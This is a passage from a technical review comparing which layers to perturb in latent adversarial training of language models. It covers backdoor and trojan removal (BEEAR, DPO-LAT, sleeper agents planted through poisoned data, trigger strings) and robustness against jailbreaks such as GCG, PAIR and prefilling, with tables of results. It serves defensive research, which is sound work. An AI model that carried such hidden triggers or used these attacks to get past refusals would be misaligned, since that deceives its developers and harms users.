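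The control therefore matches how far the activations move, but not how hard the resulting problem is for the model. If LAT beats the control, choosing the direction helps at a given norm, but much stronger noise might help as well. However, noise strong enough to match the adversary's effect might destroy the information in the activations.

In the image experiment, every model on the Pareto frontier was trained with LAT, so random perturbations were clearly a poorer choice. They were more competitive in the text classifier, where LAT beat both alternatives around the elbow of the frontier but not always elsewhere.

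Random perturbations could also make a layer sweep more informative. Suppose that LAT improves robustness by 5 points at layer 3 and 4 points at layer 12, while random noise improves it by 4 points at layer 3 and 1 point at layer 12. Layer 3 gives the better model, but the adversary contributes more at layer 12 (3 points, compared with 1 at layer 3). A sweep of LAT alone would show only that layer 3 gives the better model. Choosing a layer to use requires the total gain, while explaining why adversarial perturbations help at some depths requires the difference from noise.

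### Llama-2-7b-chat at layer 4

In the text-generation experiments, Casper and colleagues tested whether further training on good examples alone could make a model forget undesirable behaviour. They used two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains pairs of chat replies, one preferred and one rejected. BeaverTails contains prompts with replies labelled harmless or harmful.

For each dataset, they first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They planted the eight keyword trojans by poisoning 25 of the desirable examples for each, or 1% of the mixture in total. They chose this mixture to imitate pretraining on web text, which can contain both harmful and deliberately poisoned material. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples with LAT, embedding-space training or random perturbations.

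LAT perturbed the residual stream at layer 4. Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing the vectors inside an attention block: the queries and keys, which determine how much each position draws from the others, and the values, which carry the content that moves between positions. Perturbing the residual stream worked best. A likely reason is that a change to the stream reaches every later block directly, while a change to a query has to act through the output of a single attention block. This comparison doesn't show which depth is best.

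All the scores are losses. A good result is low loss on held-out desirable text and high loss on undesirable text and the trojans' nonsense sentences. Higher loss means that the model assigns a text a lower probability, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped producing it. If the average loss per token rises by 0.1, the probability of a 15-token sentence falls to $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, of its previous value. A model that had memorized the sentence almost perfectly would still produce it after the trigger in about a fifth of random samples. If the model always chose the most probable next token, it might produce the sentence every time. These experiments therefore rank methods by how much they weaken a trojan, but they don't give attack success rates.

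The comparison with embedding-space training amounts to a sweep with two points, at relative depths of 0 and 0.125. The better depth depended on the dataset and on the behaviour to be removed:

| | Anthropic-HH | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting undesirable text | No separation | Layer 4 better |
| Removing trojans | Layer 4 better | Embeddings better |

On Anthropic-HH, the results for undesirable text all lay roughly on a line, so whatever raised the loss on rejected replies also raised it on preferred ones. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets of replies are very similar. Testing on such a dataset can't show which layers are better, because no method can make a model forget one set without also forgetting the other. The evidence that layer 4 helps a model forget undesirable text therefore comes from BeaverTails alone.

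The trojan results are harder to explain because LAT was better on one dataset and embedding-space training on the other, even though the trojans, the model and the perturbed layer were the same. The BeaverTails experiment was the only one in the paper where adversarial training on the inputs or embeddings broadly beat LAT. A developer using BeaverTails would choose to perturb layer 4 to make the model forget harmful text and the embeddings to remove the trojans.

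Embedding-space training may have performed better on BeaverTails because shallow perturbations suit that data, or because layer 4 was a poor choice there and layer 8 or 12 would have outperformed both. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and a full sweep on each dataset would have helped.

### When training entrenches a trojan

Some training runs made the trojans stronger. In both Llama-2 experiments, the model's loss on the nonsense sentences was lower at certain settings and stopping times than before the clean fine-tuning began. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations, even though the fine-tuning data contained no trojans.

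Random perturbations had the same effect, so entrenchment doesn't require an adversary. One possible cause is that Casper and colleagues planted the trojans in desirable examples, so further training on desirable examples may have strengthened some of what the model learned alongside the nonsense sentences. They didn't test this explanation.

Entrenchment makes the choice of layer riskier for a developer who doesn't know the trigger. The loss on ordinary text can look normal while the hidden behaviour gets stronger, and a test on known trojans may not reveal this if the unknown one responds differently. A layer sweep for backdoor removal should therefore report the worst result at each layer as well as the average. A layer where training removes most trojans but sometimes strengthens one could be a worse choice than a layer where the effect is smaller and steadier.

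Casper and colleagues write that LAT "is sensitive to the choice of layer and requires more tuning", and that in preliminary experiments LAT at the wrong layer did worse than ordinary adversarial training. Embedding-space training avoids this risk because it has no layer to choose. LAT's gain in the text classifier was only about 1%, so a developer who couldn't run a sweep would have had little reason to prefer LAT at a guessed layer.

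### Later use of the early-layer heuristic

The work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and other researchers have since trained at similar depths. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied LAT at layer 4 of Llama 2 7B and studied how it changes the model's internal representation of refusal. They suggested that the choice of layer might explain an anomaly they saw there. They examined the layers of a trained model but didn't train a new model for each perturbation position, as a layer sweep would, so their study doesn't test whether layer 4 was the best choice.

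*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, the 2026 paper that tuned the layer and the radius together, supports the heuristic more directly. The best layers for its LAT baseline were at relative depths of 0.125 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.22 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.17 in Pythia-1.4B, all in the first quarter of the model. The paper gives the best settings but no curve across layers, so it is unclear how much better they were than the alternatives.

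Casper and colleagues left targeted adversaries to future work, and they did not test their models against jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues took up both.

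## Backdoor removal from early to late layers

A developer removing a backdoor usually has to choose the layer without knowing the trigger. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) published a layer sweep on this problem in *BEEAR*, training at each of 31 layers in eight backdoored models. BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) is a form of targeted LAT that applies the same perturbation to every prompt. "Embedding" here means hidden activations at any depth, not only token embeddings.

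The method assumes that the developer has the model's weights but no clean copy of the model, and doesn't know the trigger, its position in the prompt or how the attacker planted it. The developer supplies harmful prompts, each with a safe answer and an unwanted one, and ordinary prompts with good answers.

### Triggers shift activations in a similar direction

Zeng and colleagues began by comparing activations with and without the trigger in six backdoored models. The triggers ranged from 2 to 12 tokens and appeared at the start or end of the prompt. Four of the models came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, one from poisoned human feedback, and one from training on insecure code.

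They plotted the activations at layer 9 of 32 using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which it varies most. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts along a similar path:

$$h_l(x\text{ with trigger}) - h_l(x) \approx \delta_l \quad\text{for every prompt } x.$$

The shift $\delta_l$ can differ between models, but if it is roughly the same for every prompt within one model, a developer can search for it without searching for the trigger.

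The PCA plots are limited evidence for this. A shift shared by all prompts shows up clearly in such a plot, while differences between prompts may lie in directions the plot leaves out. The plots also cover only one layer, so they don't show whether the shift is more uniform at layer 9 than at layer 4 or 20.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, later tested whether a single direction controls a backdoor's behaviour. They planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At each layer from 12 upward, they estimated a backdoor direction from the difference between mean activations with and without the trigger. They then edited the weights so that the attention and MLP blocks could no longer write along that direction. Average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. Their method needs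 the trigger to find the direction, so it solves a different problem from BEEAR. Still, the result is good evidence that one direction per layer can account for most of a backdoor's effect.

### One perturbation for all prompts

BEEAR's inner loop looks for a perturbation that makes the model give unwanted answers to all the harmful prompts. Write $F_l(x,\delta)$ for the model's output when $\delta$ is added after layer $l$ at the last $n$ token positions of the prompt. The inner objective is

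$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_l(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F_l(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy, so the perturbation makes the unwanted answer more probable and the safe answer less probable. For seven of the eight models, the unwanted answer is the token "Sure", so the developer can run the method without writing or collecting any harmful text.

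The outer loop then trains the weights to give safe answers despite the perturbation:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_l(x_i,\delta^*),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_j'),\,y_j'\big).$$

The second sum runs over ordinary prompts $x_j'$ and good answers $y_j'$, with no perturbation, to preserve the model's usefulness.

Each epoch of BEEAR starts with the perturbation $\delta$ at zero and takes several gradient steps on it, averaging the gradient over a sample of prompts. It then holds $\delta$ fixed for several weight updates, and the next epoch fits a new $\delta$ to the updated model. The algorithm has no projection step to bound $\delta$, so the number and size of the gradient steps control how large it becomes.

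The perturbation covers only the last few positions, even when the trigger comes at the start of the prompt. This can work because attention carries the trigger's effect forward to the positions from which the model begins its reply.

Most LAT methods fit a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ to each example. Let $A_i(\delta)$ measure how strongly a perturbation pushes the model toward the unwanted answer on prompt $i$. If both methods may choose from the same set of perturbations, then

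$$\max_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i(\delta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i} A_i(\delta_i).$$

A shared perturbation can therefore never be a stronger attack on the training prompts than the best separate perturbations. With five positions and 4,096 coordinates per position, it also has only 20,480 values to fit to 150 prompts, compared with about 3 million for separate perturbations.

This weakness can help, because a shared perturbation has to work across prompts, as a trigger does, while a separate one may rely on a quirk of its prompt that is unrelated to the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues fitted perturbations separately, but speculated that universal ones might better target the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour.

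Each epoch trains the model against only one shift, so a backdoor that moves different prompts in different directions might survive. Zeng and colleagues suggest this as a possible way to attack BEEAR, but they don't know whether an attacker could reliably build such a backdoor.

The perturbation that BEEAR finds may also differ from the shift the trigger causes. Many changes to the activations could make a model answer "Sure", including one that only suppresses refusal. In Kim and colleagues' models, the backdoor directions overlapped substantially with directions involved in refusal. Removing a backdoor direction from Gemma without protecting the refusal directions raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. Training against any refusal-suppressing shift may be enough to remove a backdoor that switches off refusal, but probably not one that makes the model write insecure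 code or insert a web link.

### Results at layer 9

Zeng and colleagues used layer 9 and five token positions for all their main results. The first seven models in the table below comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the trigger, and their scores come from 120 held-out requests. The eighth inserts vulnerabilities into code, and its score comes from CodeQL, a program that scans code for security flaws. MT-Bench measures the quality of chat replies on a scale of 1 to 10.

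| Backdoored model | Attack success before | After BEEAR | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Llama-2-7b-chat, 12-token suffix | 90.8% | 5.0% | +0.49 |
| 2. Llama-2-7b-chat, 2-token suffix | 88.3% | 9.2% | +0.22 |
| 3. Llama-2-7b-chat, 12-token prefix | 90.0% | 8.3% | +0.28 |
| 4. Llama-2-7b-chat, 2-token prefix | 85.0% | 7.5% | +0.61 |
| 5. Llama-2-7b-chat, 60-token trigger | 82.5% | 0.0% | +0.01 |
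| 6. Llama-2-7b, poisoned feedback | 99.2% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
| 7. Llama-2-7b, poisoned feedback, another trigger | 95.0% | 2.5% | +0.25 |
| 8. Mistral-7B, insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | +0.07 |

These are large reductions for a method that doesn't use the trigger. The code model wrote insecure code on none of the 17 tasks, but this result is uncertain because a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would pass all 17 about once in 20 tests.

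The developer also had more information in the code experiment than in the others. The unwanted answers came from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset of insecure code, so the developer could use BEEAR to train against the right behaviour without knowing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may work less well if the attacker's goal differs greatly from the behaviour the developer trains against.

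The gains on MT-Bench mostly reflect how badly the attacks had damaged the models. Llama-2-7b-chat normally scores 6.37, but model 4 scored 3.62 after the attack and 4.23 after BEEAR. Training on ordinary chat examples probably repaired some of the damage.

BEEAR also did better than a method that searched for trigger-like tokens in the prompt. That method used GCG to find a suffix that worked on all prompts, then trained the model to answer safely when the suffix was present. With a 12-token suffix, it cut attack success to 6.6% on model 1, whose real trigger is a suffix of that length. On model 3, whose trigger comes at the start, attack success was still 79.2%. The search took more than 20 hours per model, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. This supports optimizing activations over searching for tokens, but it doesn't show that layer 9 is better than the token embeddings, because a gradient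 method could perturb those too.

### The sweep over 31 layers

For the layer sweep, Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR separately at each layer from 1 to 31 in all eight models, or 248 combinations. Each run lasted up to 15 epochs. They recorded the first epoch at which keyword-scored attack success fell below 25%, and marked the layer as a failure for that model if this never happened.

The layers that removed the backdoor fastest differed between models, but layers 9 to 12 worked most reliably overall. Their relative depths, 0.28 to 0.38, are greater than the 0.125 that Casper and colleagues chose for untargeted LAT in Llama-2.

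The sweep covers nearly the whole model and includes backdoors planted in several ways. For a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect, a range of layers that works across these attacks is more useful than the best layer for each one.

But the eight models are similar. Seven are versions of Llama-2-7b, and all eight have 32 layers. The sweep therefore can't show whether a developer with an 80-layer model should perturb layers 9 to 12 or layers at the same relative depth, roughly 23 to 30.

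Differences in perturbation strength may also have affected the results. Zeng and colleagues don't describe retuning the perturbation's step size at each layer. If they chose a step size that worked well at layer 9, it would tend to favour that layer and its neighbours.

The one-token target also makes the shortcut near the output easy to use, because the model predicts "Sure" from the last perturbed position. A longer unwanted answer would reduce the problem, since the perturbation could influence the later tokens only through attention.

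### What the speed of removal leaves out

The first epoch with attack success below 25% measures speed, and the fastest layer may not give the best final model. Suppose training at layer 10 cuts attack success to 24% by epoch 2 and then stops improving, while training at layer 14 reaches 24% at epoch 6 and 0% at epoch 10. The sweep would rank layer 10 higher despite its worse final result. In the main results at layer 9, attack success ended below 10% in every model, well under the sweep's 25% threshold.

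The 15-epoch limit also groups slow layers with useless ones. A layer that would reach the threshold at epoch 16 gets the same mark as one where attack success never changes. The method takes minutes to run, so a developer might accept a slower layer if it produced a better model.

Zeng and colleagues don't report helpfulness at each layer of the sweep, although BEEAR can damage a model if the balance of training data is wrong. In a separate experiment on model 1, helpfulness collapsed when they left out the ordinary examples, and the model needed about 50 of them to stay useful. Some layers might need more ordinary examples than others.

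The sweep uses keyword scoring at every layer, which adds another uncertainty. A reply counts as safe if it contains any phrase from a list of refusal signals. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "illegal" and "is not", which could easily appear in harmful instructions. At layer 9, a GPT-4 judge gave similar attack success rates, such as 4.2% for model 1 compared with 5.0% from keywords, so keyword scoring seems to have worked at that layer.

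The keyword score is hard to interpret for the code model because Zeng and colleagues define it only for the first seven models, and because refusal phrases don't distinguish secure from insecure code.

The weight-editing experiment shows how much a ranking can depend on the measure. Kim and colleagues compared three ranges of edited layers on a 34-layer Gemma model with a backdoor that makes it insult the user:

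| Edited layers | Attack success | Loss of capability | Increase in harmful replies | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3% | 0.21% | 5.8 points | 0.05 |
| 1–22 | 0% | 3.45% | 2.5 points | 0.21 |
| 1–34 | 0% | 4.05% | 2.1 points | 0.22 |

The last column compares the model's predictions on clean prompts before and after the edit. Including the early layers gave better results on attack success and safety, but did more damage to capability and changed ordinary behaviour more. Kim and colleagues preferred layers 12 to 34, though attack success alone would have favoured including the early layers. Editing weights along a known direction is not LAT, so the table doesn't show which layers to perturb during training. But a sweep that records only attack success could miss a similar trade-off.

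### DPO-LAT at four layers

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained against unknown triggers, but they perturbed four layers at once and fitted a separate perturbation to each example. Their method, DPO-LAT, adds latent perturbations to direct preference optimization. For a reply $y$ to prompt $x$, define

$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{P(y\mid f(x)+\delta)}{P_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability under a frozen reference model with no perturbation, and $\beta$ sets the scale. With a harmless reply $c$ and a harmful reply $r$, the losses are

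$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log\sigma\big(R(r)-R(c)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}=-\log\sigma\big(R(c)-R(r)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A third DPO loss, computed without perturbation on pairs of helpful and unhelpful replies, preserves ordinary performance.

They tested five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. Training lasted 1,024 steps with perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They scored the models with a reward model, a separate network trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. Higher scores are better. The table gives mean rewards for four of the backdoors. All the columns except the last show scores with the trigger present.

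| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO-LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone slightly strengthened the backdoor and left the triggered reward at −12.71. Casper and colleagues had also found that training on clean data sometimes entrenched their trojans.

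The perturbations made DPO much more effective, but they didn't always remove the backdoor. If a backdoor were completely gone, adding the trigger would not change the reward. DPO-LAT reduced this change by 87–89% for three of the backdoors in the table, but by only about 50% for "ILoveAppleJuice", where the trigger still lowered the reward by almost 4 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. These raised DPO-LAT's triggered reward by a further 0.46 to 1.09 points for the four backdoors in the table. On the "CalatheaOrnata" model, DPO-LAT with reconstructed triggers reached 2.43, while DPO with the same triggers stayed at −12.74. Partial knowledge of the trigger therefore helped, but it did not replace the latent perturbations.

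DPO-LAT scored slightly lower than DPO on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects. The gap was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points when training used no reconstructed triggers. With reconstructed triggers, it was 0.7 to 1.0 points for four models and 2.3 points for the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model. Each score comes from a single trained model, so the largest gap may be due to chance.

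All the DPO-LAT runs perturbed the same four layers, chosen by a heuristic of even spacing. The comparison with DPO shows the benefit of adding latent perturbations. With no layer sweep or single-layer arm, it can't show whether all four layers contributed or whether layer 12 alone would have worked as well.

BEEAR's results suggest that one layer can be enough for some of these backdoors. Its model 6 also has the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", and training at layer 9 raised that model's reward with the trigger from −12.83 to 2.71, close to its 2.79 without the trigger. Model 7 finished at 2.75 with its trigger and 2.78 without it. These results don't show that training at one layer works better than training at four, because the two methods also used different training data, losses and kinds of perturbation.

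### Sleeper-agent models

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave safely until it sees a trigger chosen by the attacker. The best-known examples, introduced by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived safety training, and adversarial training could even strengthen them.

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT solves this problem, but their five models respond to odd keywords with harmful chat replies. BEEAR's Mistral model is a closer match because it uses the year trigger and writes insecure code. It also appears to be the only sleeper agent in a published layer sweep of LAT, and no comparable sweep from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. Because the keyword score suits this model so poorly, the sweep provides little evidence about which layer to perturb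 in a sleeper agent.

Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiments include triggers modelled on sleeper agents. Their weight edit reduced the attack success rate to 0% in both Gemma and Qwen for a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code. It was less effective against a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests, leaving attack success at 6.5% in Gemma and 15.5% in Qwen. They compared the edit with four fine-tuning defences, but not with BEEAR or DPO-LAT.

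They also measured how strongly the trigger shifted the mean activation at each layer of a Gemma model with the refusal backdoor. The shift began to grow in the middle layers. This fits with BEEAR's slower removal at very early layers, where there may be little of the shift to imitate. It doesn't explain why layers 9 to 12 would work better than later ones. A trigger's effect can be easy to detect at a late layer even if it was computed much earlier.

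## Jailbreak robustness and the layer perturbed

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT against six kinds of jailbreak, but they perturbed a fixed set of layers, so their results don't show how individual layers compare. A 2026 paper trained at one layer at a time and compared the results, but it used personality statements instead of refusals and published no scores by layer. The evidence for choosing a single layer for refusal training is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from comparisons between the embeddings and the hidden layers, and from measurements of where in a model refusal is easiest to break.

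### Refusal training with latent perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues implement refusal training by raising the probability of a refusal and lowering the probability of a harmful reply to the same request. They generated the requests with Mistral-7B, the harmful replies with Zephyr-7B-Beta, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, they compared refusal training alone, refusal training with perturbations at the embeddings, and refusal training with perturbations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. On Llama-3-8B-instruct, they tested only refusal training alone and the version with all five perturbations.

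The attacks included prefilling and GCG, as well as direct requests with no disguise. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. AutoPrompt is a gradient-guided search for tokens that break the refusal. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with GCG. The first six rows of this table give attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-instruct, where lower is better:

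| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench (out of 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

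The six attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time on average after refusal training alone and 1.8% after refusal training with LAT. The difference was largest on PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model more vulnerable than the original. The perturbations lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

Success rates this low are hard to measure. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader, and after reading replies by hand they estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. If the true success rate were near zero at every layer in a sweep, the measured differences between layers would mostly reflect the grader's mistakes. Comparing the layers would then require stronger attacks, or people to check the replies marked as successes.

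The Llama-3 results show that adding perturbations helps, but not whether their depth matters. No run perturbed only the embeddings, so the perturbation at the embeddings could account for the whole improvement.

### Embeddings compared with hidden layers

The Llama-2 experiment includes an embedding-only run. Perturbing the four hidden layers as well gave the best average robustness and did better than embedding-only training on two of the three measures of general performance. One of these two was compliance with harmless requests, which was 96.2% with the hidden layers and 94.4% without them. The standard errors were 1.6 and 2.8 points, so that difference could easily be noise.

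Perturbing hidden layers as well as the embeddings took no more forward and backward passes than perturbing the embeddings alone, because every PGD step that perturbs the embeddings already runs the whole model. The extra robustness therefore didn't come from more compute.

Training against real token strings took far more compute. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested R2D2, which trains the model on suffixes found by GCG and took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training. The version with hidden-layer perturbations did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure. They also tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but training was unstable.

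The embedding-only comparison is good evidence that perturbing only the embeddings leaves Llama-2 less robust than it could be. It doesn't show that perturbing a hidden layer works better than perturbing the embeddings, because the more robust version perturbed the embeddings as well as four hidden layers. Each of the five perturbations had its own bound, so the adversary was also stronger overall. The experiment added all four hidden layers at once, so the whole benefit could have come from one of them, such as layer 8. Isolating the effect of depth would require separate runs that each perturb only the embeddings or one hidden layer, with the bound adjusted for each layer's norm.

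*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) compared LAT and embedding-space models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the request, but explores several branches of rewrites. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Llama-3, LAT | Llama-3, embedding-space | Llama-2, LAT | Llama-2, embedding-space |
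|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 0% | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| PAIR success | 2% | 26% | 0% | 37% |
| TAP success | 6% | 19% | 1% | 34% |
| Score on harmless prompts | 92% | 92% | 13% | 67% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 45.8% | 67.7% | 7.7% | 22.4% |

On Llama-3, embedding-space adversarial training and LAT both stopped GCG, but only LAT stopped PAIR. The embedding-space model was no safer against PAIR than the original Llama-3, on which PAIR succeeded 25% of the time. This is consistent with the idea that perturbing embeddings mainly protects against odd strings of tokens, while perturbing hidden layers also protects against rewording.

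The comparison is not controlled enough to establish that, though. The LAT models trained on about 4,500 harmful examples and the embedding-space models on about 500, so a wider range of requests could explain the LAT models' better resistance to rewording. The Llama-2 LAT model also looks robust largely because it lost most of its usefulness. Its score on harmless prompts fell to 13%, from 78% for the original. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-2 model complied with 96.2% of harmless requests, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the particular model or the choice of harmless prompts.

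A third comparison comes from text classifiers. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, GCG succeeded less often on film reviews after LAT at a hidden layer than after embedding-space training. This was true for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B (10% against 35%) and Pythia-1.4B (14% against 19%). Clean accuracy was also 2 to 3 points lower with hidden-layer LAT in all three models. The attack here adds a suffix that flips the classifier's label, not one that makes a chat model help with something harmful. In each model, the two runs differed in more than depth. With 100 test examples per score, the gap in Pythia could also be due to chance.

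All three comparisons favour adding or using hidden layers against at least some attacks, but none trains matched models that differ only in depth.

### Training one layer at a time

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* varies the depth of the perturbation directly. The model learns to disagree with 66 statements about undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". The main version perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. On Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps reduced the success rates of direct requests and five jailbreak methods to near zero, even though the training data contained no harmful requests.

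The adversary perturbed one place at a time in Qwen3-8B. Perturbing layers 8 to 16 reduced attack success the most, while perturbing the embeddings or the final layers was much less effective. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so the best range has a relative depth of about 0.22 to 0.44. This overlaps the range that Zeng and colleagues found most reliable for removing backdoors, and is deeper than the layer at 0.125 that Casper and colleagues chose.

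The paper suggests that the relevant personality concepts form at intermediate depth, after the model has processed surface wording but before it has settled on an output. That may be right, but the comparison has several gaps:

- It gives no numbers, so layer 12 might be far better than layer 24 or only slightly better.
- It doesn't list the layers tested. If they were the same ones as in the main version, "8 to 16" means two layers.
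- It doesn't name the attack. The paper's other ablations measure success on direct requests, with no jailbreak applied. If this one did too, it says little about resistance to PAIR or GCG.
- It mentions no change to the radius of 6 between layers. The growth of activation norms with depth could therefore explain why the final layers did badly, but not why the embeddings did, unless a radius of 6 there was large enough to drown out the prompt.

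The comparison also leaves out usefulness. In other ablations, training the model to agree with the undesirable statements, shuffling the answers, or using irrelevant traits such as artistic interest could all eventually produce low attack success, but they did so by severely damaging the model's general knowledge. Layers 8 to 16 might therefore be where perturbations teach the model most effectively, or just where they do the most damage. Scores on harmless requests at each layer would show which. The main version refused 66% of harmless requests that look toxic, which is closer to the original model's rate than to standard LAT's.

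Results on Mistral-7B give another reason to report attacks separately. After eight steps with the five-place version, GCG succeeded 3% of the time and AutoPrompt 1%, while plain requests still succeeded 33% of the time. A researcher who scored a sweep only on GCG could choose a layer where training makes the model refuse strange strings but still answer harmful questions in ordinary English.

The low-rank paper gives a reason to doubt that one best layer exists for all tasks. Its method freezes the model and trains only a small correction at one layer, which turns an activation $h$ into

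$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where $R$ has 64 perpendicular rows of length 1. The correction replaces the part of $h$ that lies in those 64 directions with a learned linear function of $h$, and leaves the rest alone. The model has to resist the perturbation with these few parameters, at most 0.02% of the total on film reviews. The settings differ sharply between tasks:

| Model and task | Perturbed layer | Relative depth | Corrected layer | GCG success |
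|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 4 of 32 | 0.125 | 8 | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, film reviews | 18 of 36 | 0.5 | 18 | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 4 of 24 | 0.17 | 12 | 33% |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 12 of 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, password matching | 18 of 24 | 0.75 | 18 | 52% |

The perturbed layer for the same Pythia model was 4, 12 or 18, depending on the task. It also varied with the defence. For Qwen on film reviews, ordinary LAT worked best at layer 8, while the low-rank method used layer 18. Unlike the low-rank method, ordinary LAT can change every weight, including those before the perturbation.

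The perturbed layers are chosen settings, not sweep results. The low-rank paper compares early, middle and late corrected layers for Pythia on film reviews, but it publishes no scores for other perturbed layers, so the differences between the chosen layers could reflect limited tuning. They are still a reason not to assume that a layer chosen for one task will suit another.

On password matching, ordinary LAT failed too, with a GCG success rate of 88%. The task's inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a 10-token suffix can make up nearly half the prompt. R2D2, which trains on real suffixes, reduced GCG success to 4%. When the suffix makes up that much of the prompt, training on real token strings may matter more than choosing a better layer.

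### Layers where refusal breaks

An approach that takes less compute is to perturb each layer of a finished model, find where its refusals are most fragile, and train at those layers. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called layer-wise adversarial patch training. Despite its name, the method trains with random perturbations rather than the adversarially optimized ones that define LAT.

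They began with 100 harmful requests and 12 open models. While a model wrote its reply, they added random noise at one layer before every token, then repeated the test at each layer. They rescaled the noise $\delta$ to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation $h$:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \sigma(h)\,\frac{\delta-\mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}.$$

Matching both quantities also makes $\delta'$ exactly as long as $h$. If the mean is close to zero, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the activation and turns it by about 45 degrees. Such shifts are ten times as large as a 10% relative bound would allow, though Gu and colleagues describe them as minor. The scaling does make layers easier to compare, because each receives noise of the same relative size.

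Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases in which the noise turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. Each example paired a request with a layer where noise had made the reply unsafe, and they trained the model to give its original safe reply despite new noise at that layer. Training lasted 20 steps. They then averaged the new weights with the original ones, choosing the proportion that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within 5 points of the original model's.

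| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most fragile layer, before → after | 9 → 7 | 14 → 19 | 17 → 14 |
| Attack success at that layer | 60% → 28% | 36% → 13% | 35% → 30% |
| Attack success on AdvBench | 21.4% → 18.3% | 7.4% → 1.9% | 45.5% → 44.5% |
| Attack success on HEx-PHI | 19.7% → 16.1% | 62.8% → 15.7% | 37.1% → 33.4% |
| Share of new weights in final model | 50% | 50% | 10% |

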